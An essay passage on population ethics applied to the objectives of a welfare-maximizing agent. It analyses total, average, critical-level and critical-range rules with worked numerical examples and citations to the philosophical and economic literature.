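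One way to resist such conclusions is to say that the interests of more complex beings count for more. Sebo's *Moral Circle Explosion* contrasts two positions. Peter Singer holds that equal suffering matters equally, whoever suffers, so an elephant's suffering counts for more than a mouse's only if there is more of it. Shelly Kagan thinks the elephant's suffering counts for more even if the amounts are equal, because the elephant has a higher moral status.

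Kagan's view can reverse the choice between small and large beings. Suppose that welfare grows with body mass to the power 0.6 and moral status with mass to the power 0.2. On Singer's view the exponent is 0.6, which is below 3/4, so the agent chooses the smallest beings. On Kagan's view the agent multiplies welfare by status, which gives an exponent of 0.8, above 3/4, so it chooses the largest beings, and it doesn't choose humans in either case.

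Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong raise a similar problem for anyone who gives humans priority because of their rationality, emotional depth or artistic achievements. Future beings might have more of all of these, and it would be suspiciously convenient if humans were just above the only threshold that matters. This is a strong objection to claims of human superiority, but it leaves open the more modest view that people may favour humans because they are human, much as parents favour their own children. That view would give humans a reason to limit what the agent may do, but the agent would have no such reason of its own.

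### Making moral weight follow resource needs

*Moral Value for Sentient Animals* tries to remove the incentive to replace large beings with small ones. It argues that if every ant counted as much as a human, the world's estimated 20 quadrillion ants would outweigh humanity by a factor of a few million. An AI system that maximized the total would phase out humans to make room for more ants, then replace the ants with something smaller. It might keep about a hundred people if its rules forbade extinction.

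Giving more weight to more capable brains still favors small animals if the weight rises too slowly. The essay considers making weight proportional to the logarithm of the number of synapses, which gives a human about 14 units and an ant about 8. An ant would then have more than half a human's weight while using a ten-millionth of the resources.

The essay's solution is to make a being's moral weight proportional to the resources its kind needs. Suppose a being needs *r* units of resources and has a weight of *k* × *r*, where *k* is a constant. Its life scores *q* on a scale from 0 for a neutral life to 1 for the best possible for its kind. Its contribution per unit of resources is then *k* × *r* × *q*/*r*, which equals *k* × *q*. Because *r* cancels out, the agent has no reason to prefer ants to humans just because ants need less.

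The agent may still prefer ants because they are easier to satisfy. If a standard allocation brings humans to 80 per cent of their best possible lives and ants to 99 per cent, the agent puts all its resources into ants. Under the essay's solution, each species must yield the same weighted welfare per unit of resources. This total includes everything the species needs, with each item valued by its scarcity. The agent would then be indifferent between species.

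But an agent that gives equal scores to a world of humans, a world of ants and every mixture of the two could still choose any of them. If someone set the ants' weight 1 per cent too high, it would choose a world of nothing but ants. By the essay's own account, someone would have to recalculate the weights for tens of millions of species, many still undiscovered, whenever the available resources changed.

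It also admits that the weighting is a "fudge factor" chosen to produce the desired outcome. The most plausible justification it offers is that every species should have an equal claim, shared among its members, so each ant would get a tiny weight because there are so many ants. Taken literally, this would make a hundred humans count for as much as ten billion equally happy ones, so the agent could raise its score by keeping the population tiny and making everyone a little happier.

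The essay therefore suggests a compromise in which each individual's weight falls more slowly as its species grows, for example in proportion to *P*^(−*k*), where *P* is the population and *k* is now a small fraction. With *k* = 0.1, ten billion humans would count for about 16 million times as much as a hundred equally happy ones, instead of a hundred million times as much. An agent with this objective would have reason to keep some members of many species, because each individual's weight rises as its species becomes rarer, but it would no longer be maximizing total welfare.

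Weighting by resource needs would have another problem even if someone could get all the numbers right. Suppose two computers run identical minds with identical experiences, but one uses a tenth as much energy as the other. Under this rule, the efficient mind's joys and pains count for a tenth as much. An agent could therefore make a being's agony matter less by redesigning the being to need less food.

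The essay recommends giving animals moral weight only to the extent that humans care about them, at least until technology is much more advanced. That would stop ants from displacing people, but only by leaving the ants' own welfare out of the objective.

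## Average-welfare objectives

An agent that maximizes average welfare gains nothing from a larger population in itself, so it has no reason to replace humans with a huge number of ants. But population size is one of Russell's unconstrained variables, and when resources are fixed, the agent does best by making the population as small as possible.

### One being with everything

If an agent divides *R* units of resources equally among *N* identical beings, their average welfare is *u*(*R*/*N*). As long as extra resources always help, average welfare rises whenever *N* falls. *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) concludes that a population of one maximizes average welfare, however large *R* is. If population size did not have to be a whole number, there would be no best population, because a smaller one would always have higher average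 welfare.

With 100 units and a welfare of ln *c*, the agent creates one being with a welfare of 4.6, whereas under the total rule it would create 37 beings. With 2,424 units it still creates only one, with a welfare of 7.8. Growth models can give a similar result. Renström and Spataro, in *The optimum growth rate for population under critical-level utilitarianism*, find that the average rule sets population growth to its minimum.

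If a being can use only a limited amount of resources, larger populations can maximize average welfare just as well as a single being. Suppose a being's welfare stops rising once it has 40 units of resources. With a million units, the agent could create anywhere from one to 25,000 beings with 40 units each, and all of these populations would have the same average welfare. A trivial detail of the agent's search could then determine whether it creates one excellent life or 25,000.

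When the agent can also choose the kind of being, it looks for the highest welfare that any being can reach, not the most welfare per unit of resource. In the earlier choice between ten people at 50, a thousand small animals at 0.6 and one giant mind at 700, the giant mind scores highest under both rules. If its welfare were only 400, the animals would score highest under the total rule, but the giant mind would still score highest under the average rule. If the score counts welfare over whole lives, the agent would also rather extend one good life than start another.

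Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, gives the name Reversed Repugnant Conclusion to the underlying ranking, in which, for any population with very high welfare, a single person with slightly higher welfare would be better. The introductory article *Population Ethics* gives an example in which ten billion extremely happy people rank below one person who is very slightly happier. This is arguably a clearer case of edge instantiation than Parfit's Z. Some people defend Z, but someone who asks for a high average is probably picturing a flourishing society, not a single person.

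### Who counts in the average

Anyone with below-average welfare lowers the average, so the agent would score higher without them. How this affects people who already exist depends on whose welfare the agent averages.

Suppose the agent averages welfare only over people alive now, and three people have welfare levels of 90, 60 and 30. The average is 60. It rises to 75 if the worst-off person dies and to 90 if the next one does too. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, point out that an average taken over a single period recommends painlessly killing anyone below it, provided nobody else is affected. They therefore average lifetime welfare over everyone who ever lives. Killing someone then shortens a life without removing it from the average. If the three figures were lifetime totals and an early death cut the worst-off person's from 30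 to 12, the average would fall from 60 to 54.

Averaging over everyone who ever lives protects existing people only as far as the total rule would. The agent cannot change how many people have already been born, so it would still sacrifice one of them if the others gained more than that person lost. It also has a reason to prevent the birth of anyone whose welfare would be below average. If a hundred people each have a welfare of 100, the agent would let everyone's welfare fall to 76 to prevent the birth of a hundred more people at 50, since those births would bring the average down to 75.

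A comment under *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources* claims that the total and average rules both favour replacing unhappy people with happier ones, but that only the total rule favours replacing people who use resources inefficiently. The second claim is true only when the replacement changes the number of people. Suppose everyone has a welfare of 80, and one person needs 40 units of resources to reach it. Replacing that person with two people who each need 20 units to reach a welfare of 60 raises the total and lowers the average. Replacing them with one person who needs 20 units to reach 80 frees 20 units for everyone else, which raises both the total and the average.

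Counting everyone who ever lives has the odd consequence that the agent's choices depend on the distant past. Blackorby and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which a parent can either help a disabled child or have a second child. Helping the child gives the parent a welfare of 6 and the child 5. Having a second child gives the parent 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who died long ago. If Euclid's welfare was 4, helping the child gives the higher average, 5 against 4. If it was −10, having a second child gives the higher average, 1/2 against 1/3.

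An agent could avoid this by averaging only over the part of the world it can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that such an agent can work against itself. In their example, the agent first creates either one person at 0, who will be dead before the next choice, or one person at −1, who will live after it. It then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If it starts with the person at 0, it will later ignore them and create the one person at 6, for an overall average of 3. If it starts with the person at −1, it will later create the three people at 5, because they raise the average more, for an overall average of 3.5. The agent foresees this and creates the person at −1. The person at 0 followed by the three people at 5 would have averaged 3.75, but the agent cannot rely on its later self to create those three.

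An agent that maximizes average welfare among the living would treat small animals very badly. Suppose there are ten billion humans with a welfare of 50 each and 20 quadrillion ants, each with a hundred-thousandth of a human's welfare. The average is about 0.0005. Without the ants it would be 50, so the agent would exterminate them even if they were contented. If the agent instead averaged over everyone who ever lives, killing ants would not raise the average, but the agent might still stop them from breeding if an ant's life is worse than the average life in all of history.

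### When adding misery ranks higher

Suppose again that a hundred people have a welfare of 100. Adding one person at −100 lowers the average to about 98, while adding a hundred people at 50 lowers it to 75. The average rule therefore ranks the first addition above the second. Arrhenius uses the name "sadistic conclusion" for the claim that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare.

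Adding miserable lives can rank above adding good ones, however great the misery and even if the good lives are almost as good as everyone else's. Suppose 1.1 billion people have a welfare of 100. Adding a million people at −1,000 leaves the average just above 99. Adding 1.2 billion people at 98 brings it just below 99, so adding the million terrible lives ranks higher.

*Embracing the sadistic conclusion* replies that the name is misleading because the comparison is between two bad options. Someone who thinks it bad to create a large underclass with barely good lives will prefer some other bad outcomes, such as one miserable life, but would still want to help the miserable person. This is a reasonable defence of the agent's behaviour in the cases above. Adding nobody would keep the average at 100, so the agent would create the miserable people only if it had to add one of the two groups.

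Arrhenius discusses the philosopher Erik Carlson's view that it is not unreasonable to prefer one extra life with welfare just below zero to an enormous number of lives barely worth living. Arrhenius suspects that this view relies on thinking of barely good lives as bad ones. Carlson's view doesn't help the average rule either way, because the rule also leads to the sadistic conclusion when the good lives are at welfare level 98.

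Neither defence applies when the average is already negative, because the average rule can then rank adding miserable people above adding nobody. Blackorby and colleagues give the example of two people at 6 and −14, whose average is −4. Adding a third person at −2 raises the average to about −3.3. Arrhenius describes Parfit's Hell Three, in which sadistic tyrants torment almost everyone, and any children people have will suffer slightly less than their parents. The average rule implies that people ought to have those children. A reader of *Embracing the sadistic conclusion* raised this kind of case, and the author replied only that some other alternatives to the total rule avoid the problem.

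The average rule can also favour quantity over quality when the existing population is unhappy. Suppose a thousand people have a welfare of −10. Adding 50 people at 100 raises the average to −4.8, but adding 20,000 people at 1 raises it to about 0.5. Arrhenius shows that for any population with very high welfare, there is a situation in which the average rule ranks adding it below adding some population with very low positive welfare. The rule never ranks Z above A when each is the whole population, but it can rank adding Z above adding A when other people already exist.

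### Beings who exist anyway

The same thing can happen without an unhappy population, if enough beings exist whatever the agent does. Suppose this background population has *N* members with an average welfare of *c*, and the agent adds *n* lives with an average welfare of *w*. The overall average becomes

*c* + *n*(*w* − *c*)/(*N* + *n*).

The new lives raise the average exactly when *w* is greater than *c*. The quantity *n*(*w* − *c*) is also their score under the critical-level rule when the critical level is *c*. If *N* is much larger than any population the agent might add, *N* + *n* is almost the same for every option, so the agent ranks its options by their critical-level scores. If the background consists mostly of insects with welfare near zero, *c* is about zero and those scores are about equal to total welfare.

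The first table compares populations A (10 billion lives at 100), B (20 billion at 60) and Z (2,000 billion at 1). The average rule ranks A first when nobody else exists. If between 40 billion and 2,950 billion other beings exist with a welfare of zero, it ranks B first. If there are more than 2,950 billion, it ranks Z first, as the total rule does.

The next table shows the effect on an agent that divides 100 units of resources equally among new beings. Each new being has a welfare of ln *c*, where *c* is its share, and everyone in the background has a welfare of zero.

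| Background population | Best number of new beings | Welfare of each new being |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 12 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 28 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 1.0 |
| Very large | 37 | 1.0 |

As the background population grows, the number of beings the agent creates rises from one, as under the average rule alone, to 37, as under the total rule. If welfare is instead the square root of each being's share, the agent does best by creating as many beings as there are in the background. With a million background beings, it creates a million more, each with a welfare of 0.01.

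The background also changes which kind of being the agent prefers. It chooses the ten people over the thousand small animals when there is no background, but chooses the animals once there are more than 4,940 background beings at zero. So an average-welfare maximizer that would exterminate contented ants if it counted only the living might create more ants if it also counted a vast number of past animals with near-neutral lives.

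If the background's average is negative, the agent will add some lives that are not worth living. Suppose the average is −0.1 and the background is enormous. A life at −0.05 then raises the average. Adding 20,000 such lives scores 20,000 × 0.05, or 1,000, while adding ten people at 50 scores only 501. The agent would prefer the 20,000 slightly miserable beings, even though the total rule would rank them far below the ten people.

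### Tarsney and Thomas's theorem

Tarsney and Thomas prove that this agreement between rules is general. Take any two populations that the agent might add, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ members and critical-level scores of *V*₁ and *V*₂, where the critical level is the background's average and *V*₁ is the higher score. Adding the first population gives the higher average whenever the background has more than

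(*n*₁*V*₂ − *n*₂*V*₁)/(*V*₁ − *V*₂)

members. For Z and B with a background at zero, this is (2,000 × 1,200 − 20 × 2,000)/(2,000 − 1,200), or 2,950 billion.

The theorem requires the total number of beings to be finite, and it doesn't determine how the average rule ranks two populations with equal critical-level scores. The background population must also be large relative to the populations being compared. An agent with unlimited options could always consider a population larger than the background, and the two rules might then disagree. This is why the agent with the square-root function stops at a million new beings, while a total-welfare maximizer would keep adding them.

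The rules also come to agree about how much better one option is than another, which matters when the agent is choosing between gambles. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people alive now with an average welfare of 1, and a 50 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10^17 future people from living at 2. They ask how much welfare each living person should give up to reduce that risk by a tiny amount. For a one-in-a-billion reduction, the average rule implies two billionths of a unit per person if there is no background population, four millionths if there are 10^13 background beings at zero, and 0.02 if there are 10^20. The last figure is about the same as on the critical-level rule. With 10^13 background beings, the figure depends on the size of the background, and adding still more future people would hardly change it.

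Tarsney and Thomas find similar results for many other views that do not simply add up a value for each life. Variable-value views converge with the same critical-level rule as the average does. Many egalitarian views, which subtract a penalty for inequality, converge with prioritarian rules, provided the distribution of welfare in the background stays the same as the background grows. For example, one view starts with total welfare and subtracts a quarter of the population size times the average welfare gap between two people. If everyone in a very large background is at zero, a new life at 10 adds about 5 to the score and a new life at −10 subtracts about 15.

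The exception is a view that ranks everyone from worst off to best off and reduces the weight of each next person's welfare by a constant factor. With a large background population, this view gives almost absolute priority to the worse off, and no prioritarian rule that adds up a number for each life can match it. It also implies that adding one excellent life, just below the best in the background, can be so bad that no number of even better lives could compensate. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and say it "seems crazy".

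### How large the real background is

The theorem's practical importance depends on how many beings an agent cannot affect. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming 100 billion alive at a time and a tenth of them dying each year. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10^20. By comparison, about 10^17 people would live in the future if humanity kept its present size until the Earth became uninhabitable.

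The background population remains large even if a mouse counts for less than a human. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that giving each mammal a fiftieth of a human's weight, a figure Kagan suggests for mice, still leaves a weighted population of about 10^16. Weighting mammals by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons leaves about 10^13, a thousand times the present human population. If the background's average welfare were zero, that would be enough to make the average rule rank Z above A and B in the example above.

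The average welfare of these animals is much harder to estimate. Tarsney and Thomas think it is probably close to zero, because most small animals live briefly and many die young. They also find it plausible that the average is slightly negative. If the background consists mainly of advanced alien civilizations, its average could be anything from very high to very low. An agent that maximized average welfare would then need to know how well distant populations live before deciding whether to create one more happy person.

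Others could also exploit this dependence. In another of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, people in the Milky Way follow the average rule and people in the Andromeda galaxy follow the total rule. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of small animals with welfare near zero and send the Milky Way proof that the animals exist. People in the Milky Way would then have to act almost as if they followed the total rule.

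A powerful agent would have a smaller background population than humans do, at least among living things. Tarsney and Thomas note that most human choices barely change the number or welfare of wild animals over the next century, so those animals are background for most purposes. An agent that could remove or redesign them would have to include them in its choice. It still could not change the lives of animals that have already died, and in a large enough universe it would never reach most lives elsewhere. But if its future population could grow to the 10^52 lives that Nick Bostrom has estimated for a civilization spread through space, Earth's past animals would be far too few to make the average rule behave like the total rule.

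## Critical-level objectives

Under the average rule, a new life raises the score only if its welfare is above average, so the threshold depends on everyone else's welfare. The critical-level rule uses a constant threshold *α*, so *N* beings with average welfare *w* score *N* × (*w* − *α*). The total rule is the special case where *α* is zero. If *α* is 10, a being with welfare 5 has a life worth living, but its existence lowers the score by 5.

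### Independence from the long dead

Blackorby and colleagues imagine a group of people who leave Earth in a spaceship and settle near a distant star, permanently out of contact. When the colonists face an important decision, the number of people on Earth and how well they live seem irrelevant. The axiom of existence independence generalizes this by requiring that the ranking of two outcomes never depend on the existence of anyone who is equally well off in both.

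Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, used a related axiom, independence of the utilities of the dead, to characterize the critical-level rules when birth dates and lengths of life can vary. A later result adds four basic axioms to existence independence: benefiting someone without harming anyone else is an improvement, small changes in welfare do not cause jumps in the ranking, it does not matter who has which welfare level, and every population has some critical level. The only rules that satisfy all five axioms are critical-level rules, including versions that give extra weight to the worse off.

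The critical level must be the same for every population. Suppose that adding a being with welfare 10 to some population makes the world neither better nor worse. The original members are equally well off with or without the newcomer, so their existence cannot affect the comparison. The critical level would therefore still be 10 if any other population took their place.

An agent with this objective can ignore every being it cannot affect. It does not have to estimate how well extinct mammals lived, and the Andromedans could not influence it by creating vast numbers of animals. In the earlier example of a parent who can help a disabled child or have a second child, with a critical level of 2, helping the child scores 7 and having the second child scores 6, and Euclid's welfare changes both scores equally.

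The total rule has the same advantages, so independence is not a reason to choose a positive *α*. Blackorby and colleagues choose a positive critical level to avoid the repugnant conclusion, and accept that it leads to the sadistic conclusion.

They also construct a restricted version that avoids both. It uses the critical-level score for populations whose average welfare is above *α*, the average for those between zero and *α*, and total welfare for the rest. Every population in a higher band ranks above every population in a lower one. But whether helping the child is better then depends on Euclid's welfare again. With *α* at 2, helping is better if Euclid's welfare was 10 (15 to 14) and worse if it was −14 (−4 to −3). An agent that chooses a whole population and can give it an average above *α* also still selects the same population as it would without the restriction.

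### The optimum with fixed resources

When the agent divides *R* units equally, its score is now *R* × (*u*(*c*) − *α*)/*c*. At an interior solution, *u*(*c*) − *α* = *c* × *u*′(*c*), so a newcomer's welfare above the critical level equals the welfare the others lose.

If each being's welfare is the square root of its share, the best share is 4*α*² units, so the agent creates *R*/(4*α*²) beings, each with a welfare of 2*α*. If welfare is the logarithm of the share, each being's welfare at the optimum is 1 + *α*, so raising the critical level by one raises each being's welfare by one. The table gives the results for 100 units, with populations in whole numbers.

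| Critical level | Square root: beings | Welfare each | Logarithm: beings | Welfare each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | falls towards 0 | 37 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 0.2 | 33 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 25 | 2 | 14 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | – |
| 12 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Any positive critical level makes the population in the first row finite. The level works like an artificial subsistence cost. A square-root being needs *α*² units to reach the critical level and gets four times that amount, just as earlier beings got four times what they needed to reach zero welfare.

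A low enough level still produces something close to Z. With *α* at 0.01, the agent creates 250,000 beings with a welfare of 0.02 each, although any of them would have a welfare of 1 with a whole unit. If the level is too high, at 5 for example, the agent creates no logarithmic beings, because even one with all 100 units would have a welfare of only 4.6. Whoever sets the level therefore needs to know what lives the available resources can support.

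Critical-level objectives also have a version of the repugnant conclusion, in which lives just above *α* replace the lives just above zero that produce it under the total rule. With a critical level of 10, population A, the ten billion lives at 100, scores 900 billion. Any population of more than 900 billion lives at 11 scores higher, as does any population of more than 90 trillion lives at 10.01. How troubling this is depends on how good a life at 10.01 is. It could be quite good, and with a higher critical level, the lives just above it would be better still.

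But a higher critical level makes another implication worse, as Thornley (2022) points out in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*. Two long and turbulent lives might differ only by the pleasure of a gumdrop and the pain of a hangnail, yet fall on opposite sides of the level. Enough lives just above it outrank any population of wonderful lives, while enough lives just below it rank below any population of awful ones. If the level is 10, for instance, more than 10,000 lives at 9.99 rank below a single life at −90.

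This is a strong objection to the ranking, but a maximizer would seldom choose lives so close to the critical level, because they add almost nothing to its score. With a critical level of 10, it would choose lives at 10.01 over lives at 100 only if each life at 100 took more than 9,000 times the resources. Under the total rule, about ten times would be enough.

### A critical level in a growing economy

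Renström and Spataro study a planner who controls births and saving in an economy where people produce what they consume. Each generation lives for one period, and the planner maximizes the sum over time of

*e*^(−*ρt*) × *N* × (*u*(*c*) − *α*),

where *N* is the population, *c* is consumption per person and *ρ* is the discount rate. Having nothing gives a welfare of zero. Population growth has a biological maximum and a minimum, which is above total collapse because the planner cannot kill anyone or prevent accidental births. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, and the model has no land or other fixed resource.

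The Sidgwick–Meade rule still applies, except that welfare is measured from *α* instead of zero. The population is the right size when a newcomer's welfare above *α* equals the value of what they consume beyond what they add to output. As in Edgeworth's analysis, a productive enough person can be worth adding even if their welfare is below zero.

In the long run, capital per person settles at a level that does not depend on the critical level *α*. The total rule drives population growth to its maximum. The average rule drives it to its minimum, because population growth only lowers the value of its objective. Growth settles between the two limits if *α* lies within a certain open interval. Both ends of this interval are positive, so a positive critical level can still lead to the fastest possible population growth.

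An invented example shows how narrow the interval can be. Suppose output per person is the square root of capital per person, welfare is the square root of consumption, the discount rate is 5 per cent, capital does not wear out, and population growth can range from −1 to 2 per cent. Capital then settles at 100 units per person and output at 10.

| Critical level | Population growth | Consumption per person | Welfare per person |
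|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.30 | 2% | 8 | 2.83 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 9 | 3.00 |
| 2.37 | 0% | 10 | 3.16 |
| 2.41 or more | −1% | 11 | 3.32 |

An error of 0.1 in the critical level could therefore turn a steady population into one that grows or shrinks as fast as possible. The planner with fixed resources responds gradually to a higher *α*, but this planner barely responds until *α* reaches the interval, and then responds very sharply.

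Renström and Spataro describe maximum population growth as the repugnant conclusion, but the total-rule planner does not let lives become barely worth living. Consumption settles at 8, however large the population becomes. The model has an optimum only if the discount rate exceeds the maximum rate of population growth, and this condition keeps consumption above what one more worker adds to output, which is 5 in the example. A fixed supply of land would change this result, since an ever-growing population would have to share it.

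Even when the optimal long-run rate of population growth is between the limits, the planner holds births at one of the limits until the economy gets there. If the economy starts with too little capital per person, the planner keeps births at the minimum until capital has built up, and population growth then jumps to its long-run rate. If the economy starts with too much, the planner keeps births at the maximum until capital per person has fallen.

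Better technology raises long-run population growth and lowers consumption per person. At a critical level of 2.33, a 1 per cent rise in productivity would increase population growth from 1 to about 1.6 per cent a year and reduce consumption per person from 9 to about 8.5. A higher critical level lowers population growth and raises consumption per person, so the planner's designers would have to keep raising it to stop better technology from making people poorer.

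Some of these extremes may be peculiar to the model. Boucekkine, Fabbri and Gozzi (2011), in *Revisiting the Optimal Population Size Problem under Endogenous Growth*, leave out capital and give workers a fixed lifespan. With suitable critical levels, their planner gives every generation the same consumption, unless the best plan is to let the population die out in finite time. Renström and Spataro's model also requires a discount rate, but the axioms of the 1995 paper rule out discounting future people's welfare.

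### One critical level for every kind of mind

A critical level stops the agent from creating too many poor people, and can also stop it from replacing people with small animals. In the earlier choice between ten people at 50 and a thousand small animals at 0.6, the animals score higher under the total rule. With a critical level of 1, the people score 490 and the animals −400.

The level also affects the size of the beings the agent designs. Suppose that energy needs grow with body mass to the power 3/4 and welfare with body mass to the power 0.6, and that a 70-kilogram human has a welfare of 50. The total rule then favours the smallest beings possible. A positive critical level makes the best being one with a welfare of 5*α*:

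| Critical level | Welfare of the best being | Body mass of the best being |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 32 grams |
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 kilograms |
| 10 | 50 | 70 kilograms |
| 100 | 500 | 3,250 kilograms |

An agent with a critical level of 10 would create human-sized beings, but only because someone chose that level. With the same level and a slightly different exponent, it would create beings of another size.

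Animals that cannot reach the critical level contribute much less to the score under this rule than under the total rule. If an ant at its happiest has a welfare of 0.0005 and *α* is 10, each ant lowers the score by almost 10. The world's 20 quadrillion ants would lower it by about 200 quadrillion, while ten billion people with a welfare of 50 each would raise it by only 400 billion. The agent would have an overwhelming reason to prevent ants from being born.

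Scoring whole lives gives existing ants some protection, as it did under the average rule, but very little. Killing a fertile ant lowers the score by at most 0.0005, while each birth this prevents raises it by almost 10.

People already decide how many animals of some species exist. *Pigs and Guinea Pigs* (Blackorby and Donaldson, 1992) combines simple economic models of farming and animal research with ethical criteria that consider both the number of animals and their welfare. Blackorby and Donaldson find that even when using animals is morally acceptable, unregulated markets lead to too many food animals and too much reliance on animals in research. A critical level above zero strengthens the case for smaller herds, because adding a pig with a mildly pleasant life can then make the outcome worse.

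### Different levels for different species

If animals had a lower critical level, adding contented ants would no longer count as a loss. In *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, Cato and Ishida (2022) examine a rule that subtracts one critical level from each human's welfare and another from each animal's. They note that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson set the human level higher, on the grounds that people can care about their own past and future in ways mice and fish cannot.

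Species-relative critical levels restore the incentive to replace people with animals, and even strengthen it. With a critical level of 10 for humans and zero for animals, the ten people score 400 and the thousand animals score 600, so the gap grows from 100 under the total rule to 200. Williamson (2021), in *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism*, argues that both universal and species-relative levels lead to serious problems. In one of Williamson's cases, which Cato and Ishida quote, a single mayfly just above the insect level outranks a large human civilization in which everyone has a good life just below the human level. If ten billion people each have a welfare of 9.9, they score −1 billion, while the mayfly scores slightly above zero.

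Cato and Ishida prove that the rule must lead to one of two conclusions if the two levels differ and neither is negative. If the animal level is zero, enough animals with barely good lives outrank any human population, however happy. If it is above zero, one miserable human can outrank any large enough population of animals whose lives are worth living. For example, with levels of zero for humans and 1 for animals, one person with a welfare of −50 ranks above 126 animals with a welfare of 0.6 each. Giving human welfare extra weight does not remove the dilemma.

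They lean towards accepting the second conclusion, with a higher critical level for animals than for humans. Part of their case concerns the Eloi, imaginary humans with much less cognitive capacity than real ones. If greater capacity calls for a higher critical level, an Eloi contributes more to the world than an ordinary human with the same welfare. They find this implausible.

The example is more troubling when an agent can design minds. Suppose the critical level is 10 for humans and 1 for Eloi. A human with a welfare of 12 adds 2 to the score and an Eloi with the same welfare adds 11, so the agent could gain 9 more per person by creating Eloi, who have less capacity, instead of humans. It would also have a reason to design beings that fall just inside the category with the lowest critical level. A rule that depends on species would need a definition of species that covers every mind the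 agent could build, and biological definitions do not.

A lexical rule avoids both of Cato and Ishida's conclusions by comparing the human populations first and using the animals only to break ties. Cato and Ishida acknowledge that the rule may be speciesist, and suggest it for insects rather than for animals such as whales. But exact ties between human populations would be rare, so an agent with this objective would almost always act as if insects had no value. It would accept any amount of insect suffering to give one person a trivial benefit.

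### A range of critical levels

The philosopher John Broome argued that it is hard to identify or justify any single critical level. He described a common intuition that "adding a person to the world is very often ethically neutral", not just at one exact level of welfare. *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) traces the formal response back to Blackorby and Donaldson, who proposed in 1992 to replace the critical level with an interval.

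On Thornley's formulation, one population is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every level in the range. Suppose the range is 0 to 4, and compare one person at 5 with three people at 2. The three people score higher at a level of 0, by 6 to 5, but the one person scores higher at a level of 4, by 1 to −6. Neither population is at least as good as the other, so they are incomparable.

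Bossert and colleagues show that the wording of the test matters at the ends of the range. Adding someone at exactly 4 makes the world better if the test is "at least as good at every level", but makes the worlds with and without that person incomparable if the test is "better at every level". The choice makes little practical difference to a maximizer, which can nearly always shift a life's welfare slightly to one side of the endpoint.

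Broome's more serious worry, which Thornley develops, is that neutral lives can cancel out real losses. For example, one person's welfare might fall from 20 to 19 while a second person is added at 2. The fall is bad and the addition is supposed to be neutral, yet the result is incomparable with the original instead of worse. The same is true if the first person falls to 0 and twenty people are added at 2.

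Thornley shows that adding neutral lives can even make a wonderful world incomparable to a terrible one. Suppose an agent can create either a million people at welfare 100 together with 200 million beings at welfare 2, or a million people at welfare −100. With a critical range of 0 to 4, the first option scores higher than the second at critical level 0 but lower at critical level 4, so the options are incomparable. If the 200 million beings existed in both options, they would not affect the comparison, and the option with the happy million would clearly be better.

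### What a maximizer does with incomparable options

When an objective uses a range of critical levels, there may be no highest-scoring option to maximize. The usual substitute is to choose any option that no other option beats. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of resources equally among beings whose welfare is the natural logarithm of their share. With a critical range of 0 to 2, the agent could choose any population from 5 beings at a welfare of about 3 to 37 beings at a welfare of about 1.

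With square-root beings and a range of 0 to 1, every population of 25 or more is unbeaten, however large. A million beings at 0.01 are neither better nor worse than 25 beings at 2, so the objective allows the agent to create them. Raising the bottom of the range to 0.1 would cap the population at 2,500, so the bottom of the range matters most for ruling out worlds like Z.

An agent that accepted any change that is not for the worse could again end up with something worse, as in Parfit's repeated additions. It could plan for one person at welfare level 20, switch to one at 19 and another at 2, and then drop the second person, leaving only one person at 19.

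An agent could instead keep its current plan until it finds one that is better at every critical level. This avoids the sequence above, but makes the outcome depend on the agent's first plan. If that plan was for a million square-root beings at 0.01, the agent would never switch to 25 beings at 2.

A cautious agent might judge each option by its lowest score anywhere in the range of critical levels. A higher critical level always lowers a population's score, so this agent would behave exactly like a critical-level maximizer that uses the highest level in the range. With a range of 0 to 10, it would again have a reason to prevent the births of contented ants. An agent that could choose any unbeaten option would have no such reason, but its rule would still allow it to prevent those births.

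Thornley's Imprecise Exchange Rates View places incomparability within lives, where there may be no exact rate at which a good makes up for a bad. For example, a child who must eat a hundred peas to get some jelly may find the trade neither worth making nor worth refusing, and removing one pea may not change that. The view can therefore explain why two lives are incomparable even when no one is added, which critical ranges cannot do. According to Thornley, it also avoids every form of the sadistic conclusion and the most worrying cases in which neutral lives cancel out losses. But a maximizer that adopted this view would face incomparable options even when the population size was fixed.

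*Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) keeps a single critical level but leaves populations of different sizes unranked when their scores differ only slightly. This could be much easier for an agent to use. With logarithmic beings, 100 units, a critical level of 1 and a threshold of 0.4, the unbeaten populations have 11 to 16 beings, all close to the original optimum of 14.

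## Variable-value objectives

A variable-value view makes additional lives count for less as the population grows, whereas the critical-level rule gives a life the same score whether it is the tenth or the ten-billionth. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the common thought that population increases have more value at low levels than at high ones, even apart from their effects on existing people. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, reports Hurka's analogy with endangered species, whose last few members people go to great lengths to save simply because so few are left.

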